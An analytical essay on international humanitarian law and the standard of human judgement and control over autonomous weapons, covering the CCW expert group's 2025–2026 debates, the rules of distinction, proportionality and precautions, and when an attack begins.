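# Situational judgement as a legal standard for human control over weapons

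## Autonomous weapons and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, is the body of treaties and custom that governs conduct in armed conflict, including the use of these weapons. Apart from its treaties on mines and a few similar devices, IHL has no rules written specifically for them. Its rules on attacks presuppose that someone assesses a target and its surroundings before using force. With a rifle or a guided bomb, that person usually assesses the same object that is struck, shortly before the strike. With an autonomous weapon, the person assesses a class of possible targets beforehand, and the weapon later strikes whichever member of that class triggers it. States, lawyers and campaigners disagree about what the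 person must do for such a strike to be lawful.

### From activation to strike

The definition depends on which tasks the machine carries out alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mission includes promoting IHL, uses it in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) use almost the same words in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The definition excludes a drone whose remote pilot decides on every shot, even if the drone flies itself. It also excludes a missile that locks on to a target someone has already picked, and software that recommends targets to a commander. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A mine with a simple fuse qualifies, because nobody intervenes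 between laying it and the explosion.

The sequence begins with activation, after which the weapon needs no human input to select and strike a target. By then somebody has chosen the weapon, the area and the period of operation. After activation, sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in the surroundings. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, a generalised description of the kind of thing it is meant to hit, such as the radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon applies force, without anyone having to check that the object is what the user intended to hit.

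A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. If its profile describes a certain air-defence radar, the user (the commander or operator who plans, decides upon or carries out the attack) knows the type of radar, the area and roughly how long the munition can stay in the air, but not which radar will come on, when, or who will be standing next to it. Better information would narrow these gaps but not close them, because a profile describes only a class of objects, and which particular object fits it depends on the surroundings. Bruun and colleagues write that users "will not necessarily know" the exact target, place, time or circumstances, while the ICRC goes further and thinks that they likely will not.

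How much the user does not know varies considerably from weapon to weapon. Soldiers who bury an anti-vehicle mine know almost to the metre where it will explode, but not which vehicle will set it off or whether that will happen tomorrow or next year. A warship's crew that switches on a gun against incoming missiles knows what sort of object the gun will engage and that it will do so close to the ship, but is mainly unsure when. The user of a loitering munition does not know the exact target, time or place, only the limits they have set. The phrase "the user does not know what, when or where" is therefore true of the category as a whole but can mislead about any one weapon in it.

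### The weapons already in use

Armed forces already use several kinds of weapon that fit the definition, or have a mode of operation that does. Close-in weapon systems defend ships by shooting down missiles at short range. Active protection systems similarly defend armoured vehicles against rockets and other projectiles. Some loitering munitions also fit the definition, as do sensor-fused munitions, which detect a target before they detonate. Mines are the oldest of these weapons, and states agreed to restrict automatic submarine contact mines as early as 1907.

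According to the ICRC, current use of autonomous weapons is fairly restrained. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, military radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are stationary, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Armed forces have used them with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians led states first to restrict them and then to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines.

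The claim about supervision makes better sense as a statement about types of system, excluding mines. It cannot be a count of individual devices, because the ICRC itself classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and most buried mines are unsupervised. The evidence for the claim is also rather thin. For the human-supervised defences of ships and vehicles, the ICRC cites a working paper from February 2015, and Anews, a Turkish news outlet, noted in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. The claim is probably sound for ship and vehicle defences but less secure for loitering munitions. The ICRC also expects supervision to loosen, as it reports military interest in swarms, in artificial intelligence for targeting, and in offensive weapons that attack a wider range of targets.

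### Three rules of attack

IHL defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Using a ship's gun to destroy an incoming missile is therefore legally an attack, just as a bombing raid is. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out three rules that govern attacks. The ICRC's study of customary law also lists them, which matters for states such as Türkiye that never joined the Protocol.

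**Distinction** requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. It also protects combatants who have surrendered or are out of the fight because they are wounded. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Two ICRC examples show that this rule is easier to follow with autonomous weapons for some targets than for others. A weapon whose target profile describes an enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel is unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship. A weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well be triggered by similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The submarine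 is always military by nature, but the truck is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and its outline doesn't change when they get out.

**Proportionality** applies once the target is a lawful one. It forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A radar on an empty hillside and another of the same model beside an occupied block of flats are both military objectives and match the same target profile, yet an attack on the second may be unlawful when an attack on the first would not be. Timing also matters, because destroying a radar an hour before an air raid brings more military advantage than destroying it afterwards. Proportionality is assessed on what the attacker could reasonably expect when launching the attack. There is no legally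 fixed number at which harm becomes excessive, so someone has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and make a judgement.

**Precautions** are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians even when the attack satisfies the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A weapon's speed does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution. For example, a commander might have two weapons able to destroy the same radar, one that selects and strikes too fast for anyone to intervene and one that an operator can call off. If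 the slower weapon would reduce the danger to civilians and is feasible to use, the commander may have to choose it under the ICRC's reading of the rule.

### Why the rules bind people

These duties fall on people, not on the weapon. The Protocol expressly addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC reasons that states and armed groups, as abstract entities, can apply the law only through what human beings decide and do. In law, a person decides to launch the weapon, and so to carry out the attack, even if the weapon is said to "decide" to fire. That person remains accountable for having judged the attack lawful.

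Bruun and colleagues treat it as well established, after ten years of talks between governments, that autonomous weapons may add to human decisions on the use of force but may not replace them. All 27 legal experts at a workshop they held in Stockholm in November 2022 supported this view. The experts came from states, international organisations and universities.

International humanitarian law (IHL) binds people, which establishes who must make the judgements it requires but not how long that person must keep paying attention. A commander who relies on a radar operator's report, or on a fuse that works as its manual describes, still makes the judgement, and IHL has never required people to do without instruments. Bruun and colleagues found that states seem to agree that no treaty or customary rule stops people from using autonomous functions to inform, support or carry out parts of these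 judgements. They also found wide agreement that such reliance has limits, but continuing dispute about where the limits lie.

### Who watches, and when

Discussions of human control usually distinguish three arrangements. In one, the machine may find and track a target, but a human must approve each strike before it fires. Engineers and soldiers often call this having a human "in the loop". A weapon that can only work this way falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person intervenes between target selection and the use of force.

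In another arrangement, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can veto a strike. Crews generally operate close-in ship defences this way. The weapon is still autonomous, since it strikes unless somebody stops it. As Bruun and colleagues describe it, a person may supervise and override the system, but the system does not need that person's input to identify, select or attack targets. If the operator is distracted or cut off, the attack therefore goes ahead, whereas it would not if a human had to approve each strike.

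The remaining possibility is that the human is "out of the loop", with no involvement after activation. An unattended mine works this way, and so would a loitering munition that lost its radio link but kept searching for targets.

These labels describe how a weapon is used at least as much as the weapon itself. Some systems have an autonomous mode that the crew can switch on or off, so the same gun may move from the first arrangement to the second within a day. An operator may also have a veto but no time to use it. If a weapon selects and strikes targets faster than a person can react, the operator is watching the attack without controlling it, which is hard to distinguish from having nobody involved.

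### The forum and the open question

Governments have argued about this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has 128 parties (Italian Foreign Ministry, 2026) and prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. In 2016 its parties decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), which prepares proposals for them. Both the group and the parties decide by consensus, so one state can block what all the others support.

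In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a working description of the weapons, which Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the 4 September session, the group's chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. On that reading, a ship's gun that can fire on its own is an autonomous weapon even when an officer stands ready to stop it. The description therefore covers both closely supervised and unsupervised weapons, and it does not specify which of the two the law allows.

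The same report says that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, and states already interpret those words differently. At the session on 4 September, Türkiye put on record its understanding that they do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting the following week, again according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, while Austria said that humans must always remain in control. Austria's "always" can be read in two ways. It may require an operator to watch the weapon from activation until it strikes or shuts down, ready to switch it off. Or it may only require a commander to understand the place, the likely targets and the weapon well enough, and to limit the weapon's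 operation tightly enough, that any strike it makes will be one the commander has already judged lawful.

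## What situational judgement means and how it differs from supervision

Situational judgement is a person's assessment of whether the use of force is lawful in the circumstances of a particular attack. As a standard for human control, it allows a user to send out an autonomous weapon without watching it, provided the user can make that assessment and limit the weapon's effects enough for the assessment to hold. Continuous supervision is stricter because it requires a person to watch the weapon for as long as it is active and be able to stop it at any moment.

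"Situational judgement" is a convenient label; no government or legal author appears to have set out a standard under that name. The nearest established term is "context-specific human judgement". In the ICRC's view, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions assume such judgement. For most of 2025, the expert group (the GGE on LAWS) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its *Rolling text* (2025), a running draft of provisionally agreed points, states that the use and effects of these weapons will comply with international law only if people exercise such judgement and control.

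"Context-specific" and "context-appropriate" differ slightly in meaning. A context-specific judgement concerns one attack, not a type of weapon or a whole campaign. "Context-appropriate" describes the amount and timing of human involvement, which may vary with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), written for a disarmament programme that follows the talks, records that Brazil called the phrase an elegant way to express this at an online consultation in May 2025. Situational judgement borrows from both terms, since the assessment must concern the attack at hand but people may make it effective in different ways.

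### Two hours over a valley

Suppose a commander learns that enemy infantry are crossing a farming valley in a certain type of troop carrier. The commander launches a loitering munition that searches a fixed area of the valley for up to two hours and dives on the first vehicle that matches its target profile. If it finds none, it disarms itself and comes down in a field. A road crosses the area, and nobody is on it at launch. The carrier will almost certainly still be a military vehicle two hours later, but by then a family may have driven up behind it, or the soldiers inside may have climbed out and surrendered.

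Before the commander received the munition, government lawyers should have reviewed whether their forces could lawfully use it at all. That review covers the weapon's normal uses. The commander has to judge whether to use it in this valley on this afternoon, and a munition that passed the review may still be wrong there. Only the commander's judgement is situational, because it concerns a particular context. According to Varella, Mexico drew this distinction at the May 2025 consultation, saying that a person may judge in the abstract whether IHL rules out a weapon but must also evaluate its use in context.

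Situational awareness is knowing which vehicles and people are in the valley and where they are heading. The commander needs this knowledge, but could have all of it and still misjudge whether the harm to a family on the road would be excessive. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for an earlier meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, links awareness and judgement more closely. It argues that military rules, unlike rules in a computer program, always need interpreting for a specific situation. If that is right, the commander cannot simply collect the facts and then apply the law, because deciding which facts matter is already part of applying it.

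Supervision also differs from situational judgement, because an operator can supervise the munition for two hours without judging anything, for example if the screen shows only a green light and a countdown. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff, a researcher on military ethics, and Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament organisation Article 36, make this one of their premises about human control. They write that pressing a "fire" button when a computer indicates to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantive sense.

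The technical ability to intervene is also different from judgement. A radio link that lets the commander call off the munition is a feature of the equipment, and it achieves nothing if nobody learns of a reason to use it or if the order arrives after the dive has begun. At the May 2025 consultation, Human Rights Watch said that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to intervene.

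### Three readings

People who agree that a human must judge the situation can disagree about when the human may stop judging. They read the requirement in three ways.

Under **reading A**, the user judges once, at activation, for every strike that may follow. Before launch, the commander must consider whether a strike would be lawful everywhere in the area and throughout the two hours, whichever carrier triggers it. In the ICRC's strict version, the user must account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. If farmers usually drive home along the road at four o'clock, the commander must shorten the search, move the boundary or not launch. But after a proper assessment and launch, the commander has no further duty to follow events. If a bus that nobody could have expected pulls up beside a carrier fifty minutes later, the strike may kill its passengers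 even though the commander judged well.

**Reading B** requires the user to make a judgement at activation and to remain able to judge and act during the attack, but not to watch constantly. The commander needs a working link to the munition and a way to get news from the valley, perhaps from a patrol or another unit's drone, but can plan the next operation in the meantime. When the patrol reports the bus, the commander reconsiders and calls the munition off. This reading leaves many questions open, such as how quickly the news must arrive and whether the munition should disarm itself if the link fails.

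**Reading C** requires continuous supervision. An operator follows the munition's camera for the full two hours, sees the vehicles it approaches and can stop it at any moment, but the munition dives unless the operator prevents it. Reading C requires judgement as well as watching, because the operator must assess what appears on the screen. Readings A and B are versions of situational judgement, and C is the rival standard.

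Reading A asks less of the user after launch but may permit fewer launches, so the readings cannot simply be ranked from lax to strict. A commander who cannot call the munition back has to be confident about everything that might happen in two hours, and so may launch only where little is likely to change. One who can call it back might arguably accept a busier valley, relying on the chance to intervene.

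All three readings came up in the expert group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, covers a draft sentence that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL. Norway objected that this made a decision before activation sufficient. It thought such a decision would sometimes be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care towards civilians requires reassessment as circumstances change. Norway wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments" while the system operates, which is reading B.

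Ireland had proposed similar wording, which Singapore interpreted as reading C. Singapore thought the phrase implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway replied that the intended meaning was narrower, namely that if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to apply the result to the system then. This reply works well for the munition over the valley, where there may be an hour to act on a report. It helps less with the gun on a ship, because a crew with no time to reconsider has in practice only the judgement it made when switching the gun on.

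Israel's position was closer to reading A. It said people could exercise judgement through a system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. But Israel also objected to wording that might require a human determination "in each specific use". Taken literally, that objection leads to a weaker standard than reading A. The engineers who design the munition know nothing about the valley, so their judgement, however careful, is not situational.

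### Judgement and control

Most states that addressed the question in May 2025 distinguished judgement from control, but they drew the line in different places. Australia, in Varella's summary, described judgement as what people in the chain of command decide, such as whether to use a given weapon in a given operation, and control as the measures that determine the weapon's effects, from design and testing to mission parameters. The United Kingdom similarly described judgement as the ability to decide or form an objective opinion about what to do, including where, when and how to use the weapon, the risk of breaching IHL, and the means needed to control the weapon's effects. It described control as the means of ensuring human intervention across the weapon's life cycle and of controlling its effects in use.

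South Africa likewise treated judgement as the higher-level decision about when, how and under what conditions forces may use the weapon. It used "control", however, to mean direct operation of the weapon and engagement with it, so that human oversight continues throughout the targeting process. It distinguished responsibility for authorising the weapon's use from responsibility for engaging a target.

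Under Australia's definition, the boundary and two-hour limit in the valley example are themselves control, so a commander who sets them well and then turns to other work has controlled the munition. But under South Africa's definition, nobody controls the munition once it is searching alone, however tight its limits. South Africa's definition is close to reading C, although oversight throughout the process need not mean watching without a break.

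Mexico's account fits reading B best. Mexico described judgement as matching legal evaluations and ethical considerations with an expected use of force. It described control as covering the operational side, especially the weapon's effects, and including the ability to deactivate the weapon in certain circumstances and to intervene when the situation on the ground has changed.

Germany tied the two ideas together more closely, saying that human control implies an element of judgement as well as technical control, because people control the algorithms and operations and will therefore apply judgement within a responsible chain of command. This inference seems hasty, because a technician who enters the search boundary has technical control of the munition and no doubt exercises some judgement, but not necessarily about whether a strike in the valley would be lawful.

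According to the UN transcript, Pakistan offered a more useful formula in September 2026: judgement determines what IHL requires, and control makes that judgement effective. In the example, the commander judges that a strike on a carrier would be lawful inside a certain area until four o'clock, and the boundary and the timer keep the munition within those limits. Control without judgement is not enough under this formula, because a timer can work perfectly while enforcing a period that nobody has assessed.

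Delegates have changed the wording several times. A July 2024 draft used "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". In November 2024 the text had "control and judgement", according to Digital Watch, and by May 2025 judgement came before control. The final report of September 2026 refers to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed this last change because it thought "human judgement and control", as a single concept, encouraged people to infer ongoing human control over the system. Pakistan disliked it because "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself.

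Neither order settles which of the three readings applies, and states may well change the wording again. At a review conference in November 2026, they gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported.

### Controlling the weapon and controlling its effects

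According to the UN transcript, the ICRC told the expert group in September 2026 that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It said that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC derives this requirement from existing rules, under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

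At launch, the commander gives up control of the munition itself, which would mean steering it over the valley, picking out one carrier and deciding when to dive. Controlling its effects means ensuring that the harm stays within what the commander has judged lawful, whatever the munition strikes. The fixed area, the two hours, the single type of vehicle and the size of the warhead all limit that harm.

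A person can also control a weapon without controlling its effects very well. Soldiers who fire an unguided mortar choose the target and the moment, but may not know exactly where the shell will land. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff uses this kind of weapon to argue against preferring older arms merely because a human pressed the button. She adds that nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after releasing it, from slings to nuclear weapons. That is true, but it proves less than she suggests, because a slinger has chosen whom to aim at and the user of an autonomous weapon has not.

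The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 largely follows the ICRC's approach. It would prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects in attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Its measures include limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, and a safeguard against the system significantly changing its own mission parameters. People can set all of these before launch. The measures also include timely deactivation, but the text joins it with "and/or" to mechanisms by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. A munition that disarms itself after two hours would therefore seem to satisfy that measure without a radio link, which leaves room for reading A.

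Control over effects is thus compatible with more than one reading, as the ICRC's position shows. The ICRC interprets existing law as requiring the user to assess all possible strikes when activating the weapon, which matches reading A. For a new treaty, however, it recommends effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, which would take the law at least as far as reading B.

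Either way, the user must be able to predict what the weapon will do. A commander who cannot tell what the munition might mistake for a troop carrier has no basis for judging the strikes that may follow. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called adequate predictability and reliability essential for meaningful human control. States nonetheless removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. A duty to anticipate effects probably still implies some predictability, but the report no longer states this explicitly.

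### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Moyes coined "meaningful human control" in 2013 and applied it to individual attacks. According to Roff, he called for adequate contextual information, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for those who plan and carry out the attack. Article 36 (2016) listed the key elements as predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and action with "a potential for timely intervention", and accountability. In the valley example, these elements roughly match reading B. The commander must understand the munition and the surroundings and be able to intervene, but none of the elements requires anyone to watch a screen for two hours.

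Roff, who worked on the concept with Moyes from 2014, insists that it never meant physical control. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay, she describes it as processes and rules that people create before, during and after a war. Her account is good evidence of what the term's originators intended, but it does not bind the states and campaigners who adopted the term. Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 consultation that meaningful control should take place "at the time of attack, not long before". Depending on when an attack begins, this could rule out reading A for a munition that searches for two hours.

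Some supporters of meaningful human control also want it to do more than secure compliance with IHL. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) hold that it must help to establish accountability and ensure that a moral agent, not an artificial one, makes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. On their view, a strike might comply with every targeting rule and still lack the human control it should have had. Situational judgement is narrower, since it concerns only whether the attack is lawful. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, suggests that if arguments from dignity or public conscience persuade people, there may be value in requiring a minimum of human involvement separately, rather than conflating it with control over the weapon.

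Campaigners have nevertheless been willing to accept either "meaningful" or "context-appropriate". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treated the two as equivalent, and supported language to ensure that purely nominal human input after activation would not count. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) likewise called the characterisation more important than the specific term. Austria and Belgium accepted "context-appropriate" in May 2025 but preferred the stronger "meaningful". Russia, Israel and the United States opposed the phrase, partly because they thought it too open to interpretation.

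A US Department of Defense directive, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, uses different words. It requires weapons to be designed to leave their users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and deliberately sets no fixed threshold for what is "appropriate". For example, Mako and Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that a defensive system against drones may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition in a city. They also take the standard to mean that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. Their interpretation would amount to reading B, but the quoted phrase itself does not mention intervention.

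Roff argued in a December 2016 paper that the American wording and "meaningful human control" mean essentially the same thing, because both place the legal duties on people rather than weapons. The argument is convincing about who has the duties, but it does not establish what those people must still be able to do after launch. The gap became clearer in March 2026, when the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

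Pakistan's delegate identified the problem with "care" that September, saying that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. If care were enough, a commander who had studied the road diligently would have met the obligation even with a munition that nobody could recall. If the commander learned half an hour later that a family had driven into the valley, there would be no way to stop the strike.

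## When an attack begins and when the judgement must be made

Most of IHL's targeting rules apply to an "attack", so a requirement that people be able to judge during an attack is incomplete without a definition of when the attack begins and ends. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, because aiming, firing and hitting take a few seconds. In the valley, up to two hours may pass between the launch and the strike, and a family may arrive in that time. The commander's duties towards the family depend partly on whether the attack is already under way.

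### What Article 49 leaves open

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, but does not specify when an attack begins or ends. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that this gap is old. Lawyers already had to ask which acts count as an attack when they dealt with mines, drones and cyber operations.

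The study describes several points at which an attack might begin. Suppose a technician enters the target profile at noon, the commander launches the munition at 2:00, it reaches the search area at 2:10, and it selects a troop carrier at 2:50. The attack might begin at any of these times. Noon is the least convincing, since a munition may never be launched after its target profile is entered, but there are reasonable arguments for each of the others.

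One way to decide when the attack begins is to ask when somebody is first in direct danger. The driver of the carrier is plainly in direct danger at ten to three. But everyone in the valley is arguably in danger from ten past two, when the sensors start comparing what they detect with the profile, so this test leaves much of the choice open. Another way is to look for the human act that starts the violence, which would be the launch.

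The danger test also suggests that an attack ends once the weapon switches off, destroys itself, runs out of ammunition or stops searching. Interruptions are harder to classify. If the commander orders the munition to hold off while a bus passes and then lets it resume, that could be one attack with a pause, or two attacks. Boulanin and colleagues think that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, whereas a suspended one may not. They see the same difficulty when a user alters the target profile after launch. The classification should make little difference, though, because it would be strange if a commander who had suspended the search because of a bus could resume it without checking that the bus had gone.

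It is also unclear how to count attacks. A ship's gun that shoots down five missiles in a night might have carried out five attacks or one. In a 2019 working paper, which Boulanin and colleagues quote, the United States wrote that a single firing might be only one part of an attack, and that "the mere activation of a weapon system" might not be an attack at all. On 1 September 2026, according to the UN transcript, the American delegation told the expert group that any use of lethal autonomous weapons will necessarily be an attack. The two statements are compatible only if switching a weapon on does not count as using it.

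### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC counts each time a weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, even if the weapon fires several times at once. It also holds that each of these attacks begins at activation. If the commander launches three munitions at two o'clock and they hit three carriers during the afternoon, the ICRC would count three attacks that all began at two.

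Its main reason is that people must make the assessments IHL requires. With an autonomous weapon, it argues, they can do so only before activation, because afterwards the weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention. If an attack began only when the weapon selected a target, it might begin after the last human decision.

This argument is strong for a munition without a radio link, but weaker for one with a link. The crew of a ship's gun may still be able to assess an approaching object after switching the gun on, even though the gun doesn't need their input. The argument therefore establishes that somebody must judge no later than activation, but not that judgement is impossible afterwards. The ICRC itself wants designers to build weapons so that users can monitor the circumstances and intervene.

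The ICRC also draws an analogy with mines. Under Amended Protocol II of 1996, a treaty on mines and booby traps, several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as soldiers lay a mine, long before a vehicle drives over it. Boulanin and colleagues note that Article 3(8) repeats parts of Additional Protocol I's ban on indiscriminate attacks, but replaces "indiscriminate attacks" with "indiscriminate use" and explains such use in terms of placing the weapon. Activating a weapon is probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine, because in both cases a person takes the last necessary step and what happens next depends on what the weapon encounters.

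The analogy is helpful but not conclusive. States may have written "use" because they regarded laying a mine as an attack, but they may equally have doubted that it was one and wanted the rules to apply anyway. A mine is also dangerous where it lies, whereas a munition that starts searching only when it reaches the valley endangers nobody there before then. Boulanin and colleagues recognise this as a possible exception.

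On the ICRC's account, an attack consists of selecting and engaging a particular object. Oddly, a munition that finds no target and comes down in a field would then seem to have carried out no attack, although the commander had to satisfy the rules on attacks when launching it. Nobody could know at launch whether an attack had begun. This makes little difference in practice, because the commander's duties at launch concern what might happen, whether or not it does.

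Those duties require the commander to judge every strike that might follow before any of them has a known target. In an ICRC example very close to the one in the valley, a user who activates a weapon against a certain type of troop carrier carries out an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user does not know what else might trigger it. So the commander needs to know whether a cattle truck might trigger the munition, and whether darkness, bad weather or enemy decoys would change that.

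Part of this judgement is easier if the carriers are armoured, because the ICRC counts such vehicles as military by nature. The commander must still consider who might be near them at any point on the road.

### Adding strikes together

The number of attacks matters mainly for proportionality. Suppose the three munitions will probably destroy three carriers, and one of the strikes will probably kill a family in a passing car. If the three strikes are one attack, the commander may weigh those deaths against the advantage of destroying all three carriers. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander may count only the advantage of destroying the carrier targeted in the strike that kills the family.

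Several states, including Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, emphasise that military advantage must be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this only if the whole is a finite event and the strikes are related, for example because together they are meant to destroy a single composite objective. It gives the example of a group of loitering munitions that attack radars as part of a larger air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. If the strikes are unrelated, the user must weigh each one separately.

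If the three carriers are bringing one company to seize a bridge, the commander could probably count the combined advantage of stopping them. But if the munitions are searching for any carriers that turn up, launching them at the same time does not connect the strikes. The ICRC's limit seems right, because otherwise a commander could use harmless strikes in one part of the valley to offset an excessive one in another. Additional Protocol I already has a related rule that attackers bombarding a populated area may not treat several separated and distinct military objectives as one. Boulanin and colleagues think states still need to work out how far that rule restricts the targets a user can program into an autonomous weapon.

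### Article 57 after the launch

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions, and two of its provisions are relevant to the time between launch and strike. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. "Operations" is a wider term than "attacks", so this duty applies when the family arrives at half past two, regardless of when the attack is considered to begin.

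Paragraph 2(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target has special protection or is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. How long this duty lasts depends on when the attack begins. On the ICRC's account, the duty covers the entire search. If the attack began when the munition selected the carrier, the duty would apply only during the dive, which might last a few seconds. Anyone who wants people to remain able to stop autonomous weapons therefore has a reason to prefer the earlier start.

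Some states and experts infer from these provisions that someone must keep watching. The word "constant" suggests uninterrupted care, and commanders must monitor an attack for new facts to become apparent to them. The ICRC gives this view some support in its account of the rules on information. It holds that commanders must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own. Boulanin and colleagues cite two documents for the inference that users must keep the weapon under some form of direct supervision and be able to intervene. One is a working paper that Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement, and the other is a joint commentary by a group of states that apparently included Ireland and Germany.

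Other states reply that Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. They argue that if it required active supervision, fire-and-forget missiles might be unlawful because nobody can recall them after launch. They also doubt that a human supervisor adds much when the fighting moves too fast for people to follow. These are good arguments against a general duty to watch, but they do not excuse a commander who has a working camera feed from the valley and assigns nobody to watch it. Constant care may also take forms other than observation, such as keeping a patrol near the road with orders to report civilians.

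On a narrower interpretation, Article 57 only obliges the commander to act on what they learn. The text supports this, since the duty to cancel arises "if it becomes apparent" that something is wrong. If nobody reports the family, a commander who made a proper assessment at two o'clock has not broken the rule. But a commander could then avoid the duty to cancel by telling the patrol to stay off the radio. The duty to seek information where feasible largely prevents this, but it also means that the commander cannot simply wait for reports.

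The duty to cancel can also affect the choice of weapon. The ICRC thinks the separate precaution on choosing weapons may sometimes require an attacker to prefer one that an operator can call off. It adds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. A commander who has munitions both with and without a radio link could not choose one without the link for convenience and then argue, when the patrol calls, that recall was impossible.

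The counterargument is that a radio link may fail when the commander needs it. Türkiye told the expert group that weapons must keep some autonomy when jamming or a cyber attack degrades their communications. If the enemy is jamming the whole area, a recallable munition offers little extra protection, and a duty confined to feasible measures would not require one. The ICRC allows for such cases, but says that a weapon whose user cannot monitor it and switch it off in time must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and must have a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

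The most convincing of these interpretations is a duty to choose a recallable weapon where feasible, combined with a duty to seek and act on information. It gives the duty to cancel some practical effect without outlawing every missile that cannot be recalled. Its weakness is the word "feasible", because judging what was feasible depends a good deal on the commander's own account of which weapons were available and what military disadvantage a recallable one would have brought.

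Suppose the patrol reports at half past two that the family has stopped beside a carrier, and suppose their deaths would be excessive. If the munition has a working link, the commander must call off the attack. If it has no link, but a suitable munition that could be recalled was available, the commander probably made the mistake at two o'clock, when choosing the weapon. If no such munition was available, the commander may not have broken the law, provided he or she could not reasonably have foreseen the family's arrival.

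### Human Rights Watch and the age of a judgement

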